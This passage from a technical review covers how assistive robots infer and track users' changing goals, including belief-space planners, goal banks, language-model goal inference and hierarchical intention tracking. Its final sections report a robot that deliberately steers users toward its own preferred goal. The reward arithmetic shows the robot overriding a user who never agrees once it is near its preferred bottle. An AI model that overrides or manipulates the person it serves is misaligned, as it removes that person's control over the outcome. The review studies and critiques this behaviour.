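The helper can also wait. In one of Macindoe's examples, the helper stands on a one-way door, with the cyan robber on the far side and the red robber on the near side. The player's first move, south, is consistent with chasing either robber. If the helper goes through the door and the player wants the red robber, it has to take a long way round. If it passes for one turn and the player moves west, it can be fairly sure she wants the cyan robber. On another map, her moves remain ambiguous for at least six steps, but the robbers start close to each other,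 so the helper can hedge by herding them together.

### What the simulated players showed

Macindoe compared a hindsight planner with three versions of the belief-space planner on five maps, running 100 games per map for each version. The version that could ask questions did best overall. On the four maps with harder layouts, it consistently asked within its first four actions. The version that could not ask was only slightly worse on most maps, but on one of them it tended to risk choosing a door before it knew the player's target.

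These two versions also had a more accurate user model, which chose moves by the same rule as the simulated player. She took the shortest path to her robber but made a random move 10 per cent of the time. The hindsight planner modelled her as coordinating skilfully with her helper, which she did not do. The third belief-space version used the same mistaken model and could not ask questions, so it is the fairest comparison. It behaved much like the hindsight planner on four maps and did very badly on the fifth. Most of the benefit in these tests therefore seems to come from the better user model and the questions rather than from belief-space planning itself.

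The failure on the fifth map is partly due to the model of goal changes. The helper took the player's first moves as a sign that she wanted the blue robber, followed it through a one-way door and got stuck. One of several reasons Macindoe gives is that the planner allowed for the player switching to the blue robber later, so it underestimated the harm of going through the door if its guess was wrong. The hindsight planner assumed that she would never switch, so it treated a wrong guess as more harmful. Allowing for goal changes made the assistant more cautious at the fork but less cautious here.

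She was never going to do that. The table shows which of the models and simulated players change goals.

| Game | Values in the hindsight planner | User model in the belief-space planner | Simulated player in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cops and Robbers | No change | 10% chance of a switch per step | Never changes |
| Ghostbuster | No change | 10% chance of a switch per step | 10% chance per step of picking a ghost again at random |
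| Hidden Gold | Not used | 10% chance per step, plus changes after a search or a signal | Changes only after a search or a signal |

In Hidden Gold, a treasure hunt, the player moves on when she finds nothing at a marked spot, sees a glitter or hears the helper shout. Only in Ghostbuster, the game from CAPIR, does the simulated player change her mind for no visible reason. There the belief-space planner, which allows for changes, and the hindsight planner, which doesn't, needed about the same number of steps. Macindoe's explanation is that the dog can easily turn back after herding the wrong ghost. In Cops and Robbers the doors make mistakes hard to undo, but the player never changes her target. The tests therefore never combine the two conditions under which, based on the fork example, planning for change should help most, and the tie in Ghostbuster is little evidence about tasks in which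 a wrong start is hard to undo.

The belief-space planner was also slow. On a 2013 laptop-class processor, it averaged 1.4 seconds per move in Cops and Robbers when it could ask questions, and 6 to 13 seconds in Ghostbuster. The hindsight planner took less than 20 milliseconds, which is all the time Javdani and colleagues' robot arm has for each decision. However, the simulations could handle maps that were too large for the computer's memory when Macindoe tried to compute the values in advance.

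### NOPA: goal transitions in the definition only

Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built a helper for a simulated home, where it works alongside a person who is setting a table or stocking a fridge. They define the problem as a MOMDP with an explicit goal-transition function,

$$\mathcal T_G=p(g'\mid s,g,a_H,s')$$

where $a_H$ is the helper's action. This is more general than CAPIR's switching table, because the next goal may depend on what the helper does and on what happens in the home.

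The inference algorithm doesn't use this function. A neural network proposes 20 possible goals from the home's initial and current states, and a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps for each goal. The helper discards a goal when the person does something that isn't in the plan predicted for it. When no goals are left, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 new ones. Each episode has a single goal, and Puig and colleagues don't describe any test in which the goal changes partway.

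The regular renewal might still help after a goal change, since the helper accumulates evidence from the person's actions for at most 15 steps. But the results of those actions remain in the home. If she has put three forks on the table and then decides to stock the fridge, the forks are still in the network's input. The network was trained on episodes with only one goal each, so it would probably keep proposing goals that involve setting the table.

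The part of Puig and colleagues' system that matters most for this problem is the way it chooses help. It considers small subgoals, such as "plate on the kitchen table" or "plate in the person's hand", and gives each subgoal $e$ the value

$$V(e)=w_r\,p(e)\max(L_M-L_H,0)-w_c L_H-w_m\,\Delta D$$

$L_M$ is the number of steps the person would need to achieve the subgoal, and $L_H$ is the number the helper would need. $p(e)$ is the share of the 20 proposals in which the subgoal appears. $\Delta D$ measures how much further achieving the subgoal would move the home from its original state. The $w$'s are fixed weights.

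Suppose the helper needs 5 steps to deliver a plate, which would save the person 12 steps, and the proposals are evenly split between the kitchen table and the coffee table. With $w_r$ and $w_c$ set to 1, as in the experiments, and the last term left out, putting the plate on the kitchen table is worth $0.5\times12-5=1$. Handing it to the person helps in either case, so it is worth $12-5=7$. The last term gives the helper a reason to return objects that turn out to be unnecessary. An assistant would also need to return such objects after a goal change, although here they are usually unnecessary because the helper guessed wrong.

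With a simulated person, the system sped up the tasks more than a helper that planned only for the most probable goal. The gap was larger when the network had learned from 300 episodes instead of 6,000, which suggests that hedging is most useful when predictions are poor. The system also did better than a helper that inferred goals the same way but took the most common first step among its plans. The methods ranked in the same order when ten people replaced the simulated person, in 40 trials that included some without a helper. The system's performance did not differ significantly between real and simulated people (p = 0.40), though a study this small could easily miss a difference. These results support acting on several possible goals at once, but they provide no evidence about goals that change.

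### Whether the assistant should go looking for information

Javdani and colleagues object to a robot that acts in order to learn the user's goal because it may move the hand where the user doesn't want it, and because people dislike machines that keep asking questions. Macindoe's results give some support to the second objection. One of his simpler planners, which looked only one step ahead to decide whether a question was worthwhile, got stuck on two maps asking the same question over and over. After each answer it was still too uncertain to go through a door, and another question still looked useful. The assumed 10 per cent switching probability may have contributed, since it prevents the belief from ever reaching certainty. The simulated player answered every time, but a person would probably have stopped playing.

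Another of his planners asked only when the possible goals called for different actions. It did this by asking when its uncertainty about the best next action, rather than about the goal, exceeded a threshold. On the map without doors, it asked just over once per game on average and still tied for the best result. On the most symmetrical map, it always asked on its first turn and then took a nearly ideal route. However, it notably outperformed the never-asking planners on only two of the five maps.

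Gopinath and Argall's assistant gathers information about the user's goal by choosing the control mode and leaving the movement to her, so it avoids moving the hand against her wishes. If the cup and the bottle stand side by side, the assistant learns little about which one she wants from commands to raise or lower the hand, but a lot from a command to go left or right. For each dimension of movement, the program simulates a push in both directions and predicts how the belief would change. It scores the result by four features: the highest probability, its lead over the second highest, the overall spread between the goals, and how quickly the probabilities would continue to separate. It then switches to the mode with the highest total score. In the study, it switched only when the user pressed a button to request it.

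Eight people tried this with a joystick and with switches in a headrest. With the headrest, which controls only one dimension at a time, they needed significantly fewer button presses than when they made all the mode switches themselves. With the joystick, they made fewer switches by hand, but their requests for help offset the reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly. Participants succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the system and 94 of 96 without it. With so few failures, this difference may be due to chance. Most preferred having the system, but only half called it user-friendly. The program took about two seconds to choose a mode, and participants often requested one and then switched away without using it.

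The belief update behind these predictions allows for goal changes. In 500 simulated trials with goals that changed repeatedly, it identified the current goal 87 per cent of the time, as did a Bayesian update with goal transitions. Dragan and Srinivasa's path-based method was right 59 per cent of the time. These trials tested only the inference, not whether choosing a mode helps the assistant notice a change sooner. In the study with people, the closest thing to a goal change was the planned switch from pouring out a cup to putting it down.

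The study shows that people can like this kind of help when they decide when to get it, but it doesn't show what they would think of an assistant that interrupts them. Goal changes make the problem harder because information goes out of date. If a user has a 10 per cent chance of switching goals at each step, the chance that she keeps the same goal for five steps after answering a question is only 59 per cent. The assistant should therefore ask as late as it can, just before an action that is hard to undo, and it may have to ask again before the next such action. Macindoe's early questions worked well partly because the player in Cops and Robbers never changed her mind. Every question in his game also takes the same two turns, whereas a real user would probably mind the tenth question more than the first.

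## Detecting a change and deciding which past actions still count

A switching probability makes all old evidence fade at the same rate. That works for a joystick, because a push from ten seconds ago matters little once the user is steering somewhere else, but it works less well in a kitchen. Suppose a user has chopped fruit and switched on a blender to make a smoothie, then decides to make a parfait, which is fruit layered with cream or yogurt in a glass. She can still use the fruit, but switching on the blender is now evidence for the wrong recipe. If the assistant keeps the whole history, the blender misleads it, and if it discards everything, it loses track of the fruit.

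Ghose and colleagues, who gave the example of the mason in the rain, designed their method for this situation. Their robot decides at a specific moment that the goal has changed, then works out which of the user's past actions still count.

### From the first odd action to a new goal

The user and the robot take turns, and both can see everything that happens. Each action is a whole step, such as chopping fruit, and neither of them may repeat a step. The robot has a *goal bank*, which lists every goal the user might have, and a *policy bank*, which lists many but not all ways to reach them. The small example below has four recipes.

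| Action | Smoothie | Parfait | Oatmeal | Fruit salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop fruit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch berries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switch on blender | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fetch granola | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fetch honey | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whip cream | No | Yes | No | No |
| Boil water | No | No | Yes | No |

The robot tracks several *candidate sequences*. Each is a selection of the user's past actions that could all have served a single goal, so each represents a guess about which actions still matter. Whenever the user acts, the robot adds the new action to every candidate. A candidate passes if some policy in the policy bank contains all its actions, in any order. The robot assumes the goal has not changed as long as at least one candidate passes, and otherwise infers that it has.

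In the example, the user chops fruit, fetches berries and switches on the blender. Three recipes are still possible after the first two actions, but only the smoothie is possible after she switches on the blender. Then she fetches granola. No recipe uses both a blender and granola, so the robot infers that her goal has changed.

The robot now has to decide which past actions to keep. Checking every subset of the history would take too long, so it ranks the user's past actions by *generality*, or how commonly they appear across the goals in the policy bank. It removes the least general actions first, because an action that serves many goals is more likely to serve the new one too. The blender appears in only one recipe, so the robot removes it first. Chopped fruit, berries and granola fit both the parfait and the oatmeal, and together they form the first candidate. The robot continues until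 it has three candidates. The other two are chopped fruit with granola and berries with granola, which fit the same two recipes.

The robot then plans its next action separately for each candidate. For candidate $c$, it scores an action $a$ by the number of goals that the action would help with:

$$A_c(a)=\sum_{g\in G_c}F_g(a)$$

where $G_c$ is the set of goals that fit the candidate, and $F_g(a)$ is 1 if the action helps with goal $g$ and 0 if it doesn't. The program builds a tree of possible turns, three levels deep, and considers the five likeliest actions at each point. It adds up the scores along each branch, sums them over the candidates and takes the first step of the best branch. Fetching honey helps with both recipes, so it scores 2 for each candidate and 6 in total, while whipping cream and boiling water score 3 each. The robot therefore fetches the honey.

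Taking the steps that many recipes share also helps the robot identify the goal, because it leaves the user with the steps that reveal it. Once the honey is on the counter, the user has to whip cream or boil water next, and either step would show which recipe she is making. Ghose and colleagues call such steps *Differentiating Actions*. The scores count only the robot's own turns, because counting the user's turns as well would favour branches in which she takes shared steps that reveal nothing. Javdani and colleagues worried that a robot seeking information would move the user's hand somewhere unhelpful, but here the informative choice also helps with the task.

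### The simulated cooks

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, including pastas, stews and smoothies. They simulated three types of user. The first never changed her goal. The second began one recipe, switched to another at a random point and finished that one, without making mistakes. The third did the same but had a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step. The 30 recipes give 870 ordered pairs of first and second goals, and the researchers averaged the results over three trials.

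The researchers used four measures:

- the number of steps from the change to the robot's first correct guess, which is the recognition delay;
- how much of the session had passed when the robot made its last wrong guess;
- the number of extra steps that the pair needed;
- the percentage of steps at which the robot had the right goal.

The second measure is a useful check on the first, because a robot can name the right recipe by luck and then name a wrong one.

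The main comparison was with an adapted version of the assistive teleoperation filter from *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018). The adapted filter accounts for goal transitions when it updates its belief, and the robot then picks the action that serves the set of recipes most similar to the set served by the user's last action. Two other methods, both designed for fixed goals, served as reference points.

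When the user changed her goal, the new method identified her new goal sooner than the adapted filter, stopped making wrong guesses earlier and was right more often, whether or not she made mistakes. When the goal never changed, both methods generally made their last wrong guess about halfway through. A session without mistakes took 28.7 steps on average, and a robot that was always wrong could have doubled that. Ghose and colleagues describe the extra steps with their method as minimal for all three types of user.

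These results favour the method as a whole, but they don't show which part is responsible. The two robots differ in how they infer the goal, what they remember and how they choose their actions. Much of the new method's lead might come from letting the user take the steps that reveal the goal, and a robot using a filter with a switching probability could do that too. The simulated users also cooked only recipes from the goal bank and changed their goal at most once, although the method allows for more changes.

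The test with a physical robot was a single case, with one of the researchers as the user. The user began a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait, taking the same opening actions and the same revealing action with both methods. The robot had fetched yogurt and a glass. When the user put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender, the new method detected the change, and the robot went on to fetch oatmeal and add fruit. The adapted filter struggled to identify the parfait until the last step. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the right recipe was among the top three. The user also said each action aloud so that the program could match it to a step in the policy bank. Naming an action doesn't reveal the goal, but the mason on the noisy building site could not have relied on speech. Ghose and colleagues suggest that a camera could recognise the actions instead.

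### When a slip looks like a change

The rule for detecting a change doesn't allow for user error, so one mistake can make the robot infer two changes that never happened. Suppose the user in the example still wants the smoothie but fetches the granola by mistake. The record is the same as if she had changed her goal, so the robot infers a change and stops counting the blender, the only action specific to the smoothie. It then works towards a parfait or an oatmeal until she does something that only a smoothie needs, such as blending the fruit. Now no candidate goal fits all the actions it still counts, so the robot infers a second change, drops the granola, and returns to the smoothie.

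A belief update with a noisily rational user model would weigh the evidence from the granola against the evidence from the blender. It might still give the wrong answer, but it would also give a probability, so a cautious robot could wait for one more action. In Ghose and colleagues' tests, the user took about 14 of the 28.7 steps, so a user with a 10 per cent error rate made more than one mistake per session on average. None of the four measures counts false alarms, but false alarms should increase the measured steps and wrong guesses, and the method still did better than the filter with this user.

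The policy bank can also cause false alarms, because it doesn't contain every way to make a dish. If a user adds honey to her smoothie and no policy in the bank includes that step, the robot may wrongly infer that she made a mistake or changed her goal.

The opposite failure occurs when the new goal shares its next steps with the old one. Suppose the user chops fruit and switches on the blender for a smoothie, then decides to make oatmeal instead and fetches berries. Berries also go into a smoothie, so the robot doesn't detect the change and spends another turn on the smoothie. The more the recipes overlap, the longer this lasts. The planning tree doesn't help while the smoothie is the only recipe that fits, because every smoothie step scores 1 and every other action scores 0, so the robot has no reason to choose an action that might reveal a change. It looks for such actions only when more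 than one goal fits. Including a probability that the user switches goals would keep the other recipes in the robot's belief throughout.

Some missed changes do no harm. If the user switches from making the smoothie to making the oatmeal before she touches the blender, her history fits both recipes throughout. The robot never infers a change, but it still considers the oatmeal possible.

A user can also give up a goal without starting another. Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, treat this as a separate problem and detect it by revising a probabilistic model of what the person is doing. Ghose and colleagues' robot is unlikely to encounter such a user, because neither the robot nor the user is allowed to wait.

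### Finished work and evidence

If a user chops fruit for one recipe and then switches to a parfait, the chopped fruit is finished work that she need not repeat. It is also evidence that she now wants a parfait, but only if people who give up one recipe tend to choose another that uses what they have already prepared.

People may well do that to avoid wasting fruit. The simulated users did not, because they switched to each of the other 29 recipes equally often. Their actions before the change could therefore help the robot identify the new recipe only by showing which one to rule out. Those actions still mattered in the tests because they determined which steps remained. They also mattered because the robot can't tell exactly when the goal changed, so the last few actions before it noticed may already have served the new recipe.

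This suggests sorting the history by time instead. Fourteen actions have 16,384 possible subsets, but if the user changed her goal once, there are only 13 points between actions where she could have done so. An assistant could assign a probability to each point, infer the new goal from the actions after it, and look at the kitchen counter to see which steps are finished. Sorting by generality doesn't account for time, so it can keep a common action from the start of the session and drop a rarer one from a minute ago, even though the recent one is more likely to belong to the new goal. If real users prefer new goals that reuse their work, though, sorting by generality would do better than it could in simulation. Settling this requires data on which goals people switch to.

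### Turns, seconds and the list of goals

The program took 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action on a powerful graphics card. Over the robot's 14 or so turns, that adds about 30 to 70 seconds to the cooking, which is tolerable in a kitchen but far too slow for Javdani and colleagues' robot arm. The method also works on discrete actions, such as the steps of a recipe, so a designer would first have to divide the arm's continuous motion into such actions. Even then, nearly every joystick push would fit nearly every goal.

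Turn-taking also helps the robot identify the user's goal. The robot can leave the steps that reveal the goal to the user because she has to act next and can't repeat a step. But a real user might wait to see what the robot does, or take three steps in a row.

The most restrictive requirement is that the goal bank include every goal the user might have. If she cooks something that isn't on the list, the robot may keep inferring that she has changed her goal, because her actions eventually fit no recipe. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bank with a language model in a system called BALI. The user begins with a loose request, such as a quick Italian dinner. After each action the model proposes likely dishes, scores them against what she has said and done, and drops those that no longer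 fit.

BALI also asks questions. It does so when its uncertainty $H(g)$, the entropy of the belief, is high enough compared with the cost of interrupting:

$$H(g)>C_q(t)\,\log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of plausible goals. The cost $C_q(t)$ is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. The largest possible entropy over $n$ goals is $\log n$, so the rule compares the cost with the entropy as a fraction of its maximum. If four dishes have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, that fraction is 0.68, so the robot would stay silent while the cost is 0.8 and ask once it has fallen to 0.6. This helps keep BALI from asking questions endlessly, as one of Macindoe's simpler planners did.

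In cooking tests, BALI made more stable predictions and significantly fewer mistakes than the methods it was compared with. This stability can be a disadvantage when goals change. BALI keeps a one-sentence summary of the session, partly so that the robot won't overreact to a single ambiguous action, but such an action is often the first sign that the goal has changed. BALI also still works in turns.

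### A goal that moves with the prediction error

Shingo Murata and his colleagues in Japan avoid both the list of goals and the declared change. In Murata, Masuda and colleagues (2019), *Achieving Human–Robot Collaboration with Dynamic Goal Inference by Gradient Descent*, a neural network encodes an image of the finished task as a set of numbers $z$, which represents the goal. A second network uses $z$ to predict what the robot will see next and how it should move. If the person does something unexpected, the camera image differs from the prediction. The program measures this error $E$ and shifts the goal in the direction that reduces it:

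$$z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\frac{\partial E(z)}{\partial z}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The networks themselves don't change during the task.

*Inference and Dynamic Optimization of Task Goals by Collaborative Robots* (Hiramatsu and Murata, 2022) extends this to three networks, so that the robot can also work without being shown a goal, by inferring one from the first image of the workspace. *Achieving human-robot collaboration based on the principle of brain information processing* (Murata, 2022) describes a test in which a person and a robot arrange objects on a table, each moving the ones within reach. The pair succeeded even when the person changed the agreed arrangement partway through. A plot shows the network's internal goal moving from the old arrangement to the new one.

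The account doesn't give a success rate or a recognition delay, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how well. The mechanism has no separate test for a slip. Any mismatch shifts the goal by an amount that depends on the error and on $\eta$. It also doesn't select among past actions, although the image of the table contains their results. Ghose and colleagues object that the 2019 version relies on too short a history for tasks whose steps overlap. They consider Hiramatsu and Murata's version an improvement because it models goal transitions explicitly.

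This kind of inference can be too slow. In *Synthetic Robotics Approaches for Understanding the Formation and Deformation of Cooperation*, Murata (2023) reports that, for a related network, finding the hidden state by repeated small corrections was too slow for controlling a robot in real time, so he trained another network to estimate it in a single pass.

### Which kind of intention has changed

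A user may keep her goal and change only how she wants to work with the robot. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) therefore track several levels of intention at once. In their task, a person lines up the two halves of each of four electrical connectors, in any order, and a robot arm pushes the halves together. Some pushes fail, and the robot can't tell which, so the person has to take hold of the arm and guide it back to the failed part.

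The *task level* covers where the person is reaching: one of the four connectors, the area with the spare parts, or the robot's own gripper. The *interaction level* covers whether she is working alongside the robot or wants to guide it by hand. Once the robot infers that she wants to guide it, it moves towards her wrist, and a *verification level* takes over to check whether that inference was right.

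The program updates its belief 30 times a second from the position of her wrist. Evidence travels up the tree and probability travels back down:

$$P(x\mid k)=\sum_{j}P(x\mid j)\,\bar b(j\mid k),\qquad b(j)=b(j\mid k)\,b(k)$$

Here $x$ is the observed wrist movement, $k$ is an upper-level intention, and $j$ runs over the places she might be reaching for under that intention. $\bar b$ is the belief before the new movement. In a made-up example, the belief that she is working alongside the robot is 0.9. Her wrist then moves in a way that is eight times as likely if she is reaching for the gripper as it is on average for the other places. The belief that she wants to guide the arm rises from 0.1 to 0.47. If connector 3 has a 60 per cent share of the remaining probability, its probability is now 0.6 × 0.53, or 0.32. When she moves from connector 2 to connector 3, the lower-level belief about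 where she is reaching changes, but the upper-level belief about her intention can stay the same.

At each level, the program assumes a 99 per cent chance that the intention stays the same from one update to the next. At 30 updates a second, an intention then lasts 3.3 seconds on average, which seems short for lining up a connector. Huang and colleagues compensate with waiting times. The program records a connector as aligned only after its probability has stayed above 0.8 for 2 seconds. A request for guidance must stay above 0.9 for half a second, and a cancellation above 0.8 for a second. These waiting times reduce false alarms but add to the recognition delay, and the designer can set them separately for each kind of mistake. Huang and colleagues also weakened the user model because the original made the belief jump too readily.

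The verification level handles two situations that look alike. In one, the person thinks a push has failed and reaches for the robot, then changes her mind and pulls back when she sees that the part is fine. In the other, her hand only passes close to the gripper on its way to a connector, and the robot misreads the movement. The robot returns to its own work in both cases, so it doesn't need to distinguish them.

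The program also keeps finished work separate from evidence about the user's current goal. It puts each aligned connector in a queue for the robot to push, and that connector stays queued while the belief moves on to the next one. This is simpler than choosing among past actions, but it works because the user's wrist position, unlike chopped fruit, directly shows where they are heading.

### Ten people and four versions of the robot

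Ten people used four versions of the system six times each. One version worked alongside them but could not correct failures, and another moved only when they guided it by hand. The other two combined both ways of working, one without the verification level and one with it.

| Version | Time | Person's energy | Failed parts per trial | Rated safety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside only | 103 s | – | 1.84 | 4.1 |
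| Hand guidance only | 64 s | 31.8 J | 0 | 4.3 |
| Combined, no verification | 171 s | 13.4 J | 0 | 3.4 |
| Combined, with verification | 167 s | 8.9 J | 0 | 3.7 |

The full system needed less than a third of the effort of hand guidance but took more than two and a half times as long. It also received lower safety ratings than the two simple versions, although these differences were not significant. One participant said of hand guidance, "I felt relatively safe because the robot wasn't moving on its own."

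The clearest evidence on changing intentions comes from comparing the two combined versions. In 54 of their 116 trials, the robot at least once inferred a request for guidance mistakenly, or inferred one that the person then withdrew. In those trials, people's effort averaged 20.5 joules without the verification level and 9.3 with it. Huang and colleagues label the spread around these averages as standard errors. If that label is right, the difference could be due to chance, but the values are large enough to look more like standard deviations. Participants also rated the version with verification higher for understanding how they wanted to interact (4.7 out of 5 compared with 3.7, p < 0.05).

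So the study supports checking an inference after acting on it. It doesn't test the hierarchy itself, because no version paired a single flat list of intentions with both ways of working. The accuracy figures, 90 per cent of video frames for the task level and 88 per cent for the interaction level, come from one illustrative trial. Like Ghose and colleagues' goal bank, the tree has a fixed set of entries.

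Huang and colleagues also assume that the person's intentions don't depend on what the robot does, so their program assigns a request for guidance the same prior probability after a good push as after a bad one. This assumption doesn't hold in their task, where people reach for the arm because one of its pushes has failed.

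## When the robot's own behaviour changes the user's goal

Huang and colleagues' program does not account for the robot's influence on what the user wants. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, model this influence and use it to change the user's goal on purpose.

In their example, two bottles stand on a table. The user steers the arm towards the left one, but the robot rates the right one higher, perhaps because the left bottle is too heavy or because the robot is less certain where it is. The robot can start moving right and see how she responds. If she goes along with it, the arm picks up the right bottle. If she keeps pushing left, the robot should follow her, because the researchers expect users to distrust a robot that overrules them and eventually to stop using it.

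### A user who reacts to the robot's last moves

The user can't see the robot's goal any more than the robot can see hers, so she infers it from the arm's movements. The *bounded-memory adaptation model* assumes that she considers only the last $k$ of them. It borrows from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. If $r$ is a goal that the robot might be pursuing, $x_i$ the arm's position and $a_i$ the robot's move at step $i$, her belief about the robot is

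$$P(r\mid\text{last }k\text{ moves})\;\propto\;\prod_{i=t-k+1}^{t}P(a_i\mid x_i,r)$$

With $k=1$, a move to the right suggests to her that the robot's goal is the right-hand bottle. A move straight ahead fits both bottles equally well, so she considers them equally likely to be the goal.

At each step, the user adopts the goal she thinks the robot has with probability $\alpha$, her adaptability, and otherwise keeps her own. If she assigns probability $q$ to the robot's goal being the other bottle, she switches with probability $\alpha q$. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, an unmistakable move to the right ($q = 1$) gives a 75 per cent chance of a switch, and a move straight ahead ($q = 0.5$) gives 37.5 per cent. Because this probability depends on what the robot does, the robot can predict a goal change before the user's next command, and can make one more likely by showing clearly where it is going.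 But the model excludes goal changes that arise without the robot's influence. If the robot is plainly heading for the user's bottle, $q$ is zero and she never switches.

The robot knows neither $\alpha$ nor the user's goal $g$, so it keeps a joint belief about both. After each joystick command $u$ it updates this belief by

$$b'(g',\alpha)\;\propto\;P(u\mid x',g')\sum_g P(g'\mid g,\alpha,x,a)\,b(g,\alpha)$$

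where $x'$ is the arm's position after the move. This is the earlier update with goal transitions, plus a second hidden variable, which the model treats as constant during the task. The whole problem is an MOMDP in which the robot sees the arm's position and its own recent moves but not the goal or the adaptability. With 52 visible states, two goals and five possible values of $\alpha$ (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), it has 520 states, few enough for an approximate POMDP solver to compute a policy in advance. Unlike hindsight optimization, such a policy can give credit to a move for what it reveals. A move to the right both approaches the right bottle and tests whether the user will follow.

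### The price of disagreement

In this model only the robot moves the arm, whereas Javdani and colleagues' robot adds its velocity to the user's. The user's command here is only evidence of what she wants, so a robot rewarded only for completing the task would ignore her. This problem doesn't arise in the task for which the group first developed the model, where a person and a robot carry a table together. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), the table stays put when the two try to turn it in opposite directions, so the robot has to give in to a stubborn partner to finish the task.

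For the robot arm, the researchers add a penalty for disagreement. The robot earns 11 points for reaching the right bottle and 10 for the left. At every other step its reward is

$$R=-0.32\,q$$

so it loses 0.32 points whenever the user is sure that it is heading for the wrong bottle, and half that if she can't tell.

The right bottle is worth only one point more than the left, so if later rewards count in full, the robot will accept the penalty for about three steps of open disagreement to get it. Once the arm is within about three steps of the right bottle, the robot therefore earns more by overriding the user, even if she will never agree. Something like this happened in the simulations, where some users with an adaptability of zero began by pushing straight ahead. By the time the robot had worked out that they were stubborn, it was already close to the bottle it preferred, and it kept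 going.

### A stubborn user and an adaptable one

Nikolaidis and colleagues simulate two users, one with $\alpha=0$ and one with $\alpha=0.75$, who both start out wanting the left-hand bottle. The robot ends up complying with the first user and leading the second to the right-hand bottle.

A simplified calculation shows how the same policy produces both outcomes. Suppose that every command reveals the user's current goal, every sideways move reveals the robot's, both bottles are far away, and later rewards count in full. The five values of $\alpha$ are equally likely at first, so their average is 0.5. One step to the right loses 0.32 points but has an even chance of getting the user to adopt the robot's goal, which is worth one point. The expected gain of 0.5 points exceeds the loss, so the robot moves right.

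If she pushes left again, the robot multiplies the probability of each value of $\alpha$ by $1-\alpha$. This rules out $\alpha=1$ and lowers the average to 0.25. Another step to the right would now gain 0.25 points on average but still lose 0.32, so the robot turns left. If she pushes right instead, the robot multiplies each probability by $\alpha$, the average rises to 0.75, and she and the robot no longer disagree.

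| Times the user has refused | Average estimate of $\alpha$ | Right bottle worth 1 point more | Right bottle worth 2 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Insist | Insist |
| 1 | 0.25 | Give way | Insist |
| 2 | 0.17 | – | Insist |
| 3 | 0.12 | – | Give way |

A user with $\alpha=0.75$ refuses the first time a quarter of the time. With one point at stake, the robot then gives up on her, although she would probably have followed on the next step. With two points at stake, it gives up on only one such user in 64, but a truly stubborn user endures three steps in the wrong direction. Real joystick commands are noisy, so the robot's estimate would change more slowly than it does here.

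### Fifty-one people and two bottles

In the study, 51 people used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table with a robot arm. Each participant first chose which bottle the robot should take first, and the researchers then set the program to treat the other one as optimal. Each participant did the task three times and worked with only one of three robots. The first, the fixed robot, always went for the "optimal" bottle. The second, the following robot, helped with whichever goal the user seemed to have. The researchers did this by setting $\alpha$ to zero and giving both bottles the same value. The third robot used the mutual-adaptation policy.

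With the mutual-adaptation robot, 12 of 16 participants guided the arm to the other bottle in at least one trial, and nine did so in the last trial. Only one of those who changed gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. With the robot that followed the user, only two of 17 participants changed goals. This is good evidence that the way a robot moves can change people's goals.

The evidence that it should do so is weaker. Team performance was significantly better than with the following robot (p = 0.001) and significantly worse than with the fixed one (p < 0.001), but performance was measured as the value of the bottle that the arm reached. Since the researchers gave the lower value to whichever bottle the participant had chosen, any change of goal counted as an improvement. The participants also had little reason to resist, because the bottles stood symmetrically and both had to be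 removed, so yielding meant giving up only their preferred order. People might be less willing to change their goal if they were choosing which of two meals to eat.

Participants rated their trust in the mutual-adaptation robot at 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than for the fixed robot (p = 0.010). The rating did not differ significantly from that for the following robot, but with 16 and 17 people in these two groups, the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust. The researchers describe warning participants that the robot might not follow their inputs, but only in the mutual-adaptation and following conditions, so part of the distrust of the fixed robot may have been surprise.

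### Did the robot predict who would adapt?

Ghose and colleagues object to steering users because people differ in how open they are to influence. This model tries to meet that objection by estimating $\alpha$ separately for each user. The study tested the outcome of the resulting policy, but the paper doesn't compare the estimates with what participants did next. Three trials per person would have allowed this comparison, for example by using the estimate from the first trial to predict the choice in the third.

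The table-carrying research comes closer. In its main experiment, 69 people worked with the robot HERB online, clicking buttons to choose how to rotate the table and watching videos of the result. In the group with the adaptation policy, 57 per cent switched to the robot's way of carrying the table, compared with 26 per cent in a group where the robot had learned each person's preference by swapping roles with them (p = 0.036). The researchers also sorted participants by the robot's final estimate of their adaptability, but that estimate summarises behaviour already observed and predicts nothing new.

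In a follow-up with 58 people, those who had not adapted when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when they and the robot had to pass each other in a hallway. So adaptability seems to be partly a stable trait, although this doesn't show that an estimate of 0.75 means a 75 per cent chance of switching. Another follow-up, with 43 people, tested whether people who resisted at first would come to trust the robot over repeated trials and then adapt more, but the results didn't support this.

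### Compliance and a change of mind

A user who pushes right may have decided that the right bottle is better, or she may have stopped resisting the robot. The model doesn't distinguish between these cases. In both, her goal changes to match the robot's, the penalty for disagreement disappears, and the robot's estimate of her adaptability rises.

The difference shows up later, because a user who only gave in still has her old preference. In the two-bottle study, 12 people went along with the robot at some point, but three of them had gone back to their first choice by the last trial. The researchers interviewed those who had changed but don't report how many were persuaded and how many merely yielded. In the hallway study, one person explained, "I thought it would be easier that I switched." Another, who refused to switch, said, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." The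 model covers neither reason. The second person refused because of a belief about the robot, and might have switched if the robot had been known never to give way.

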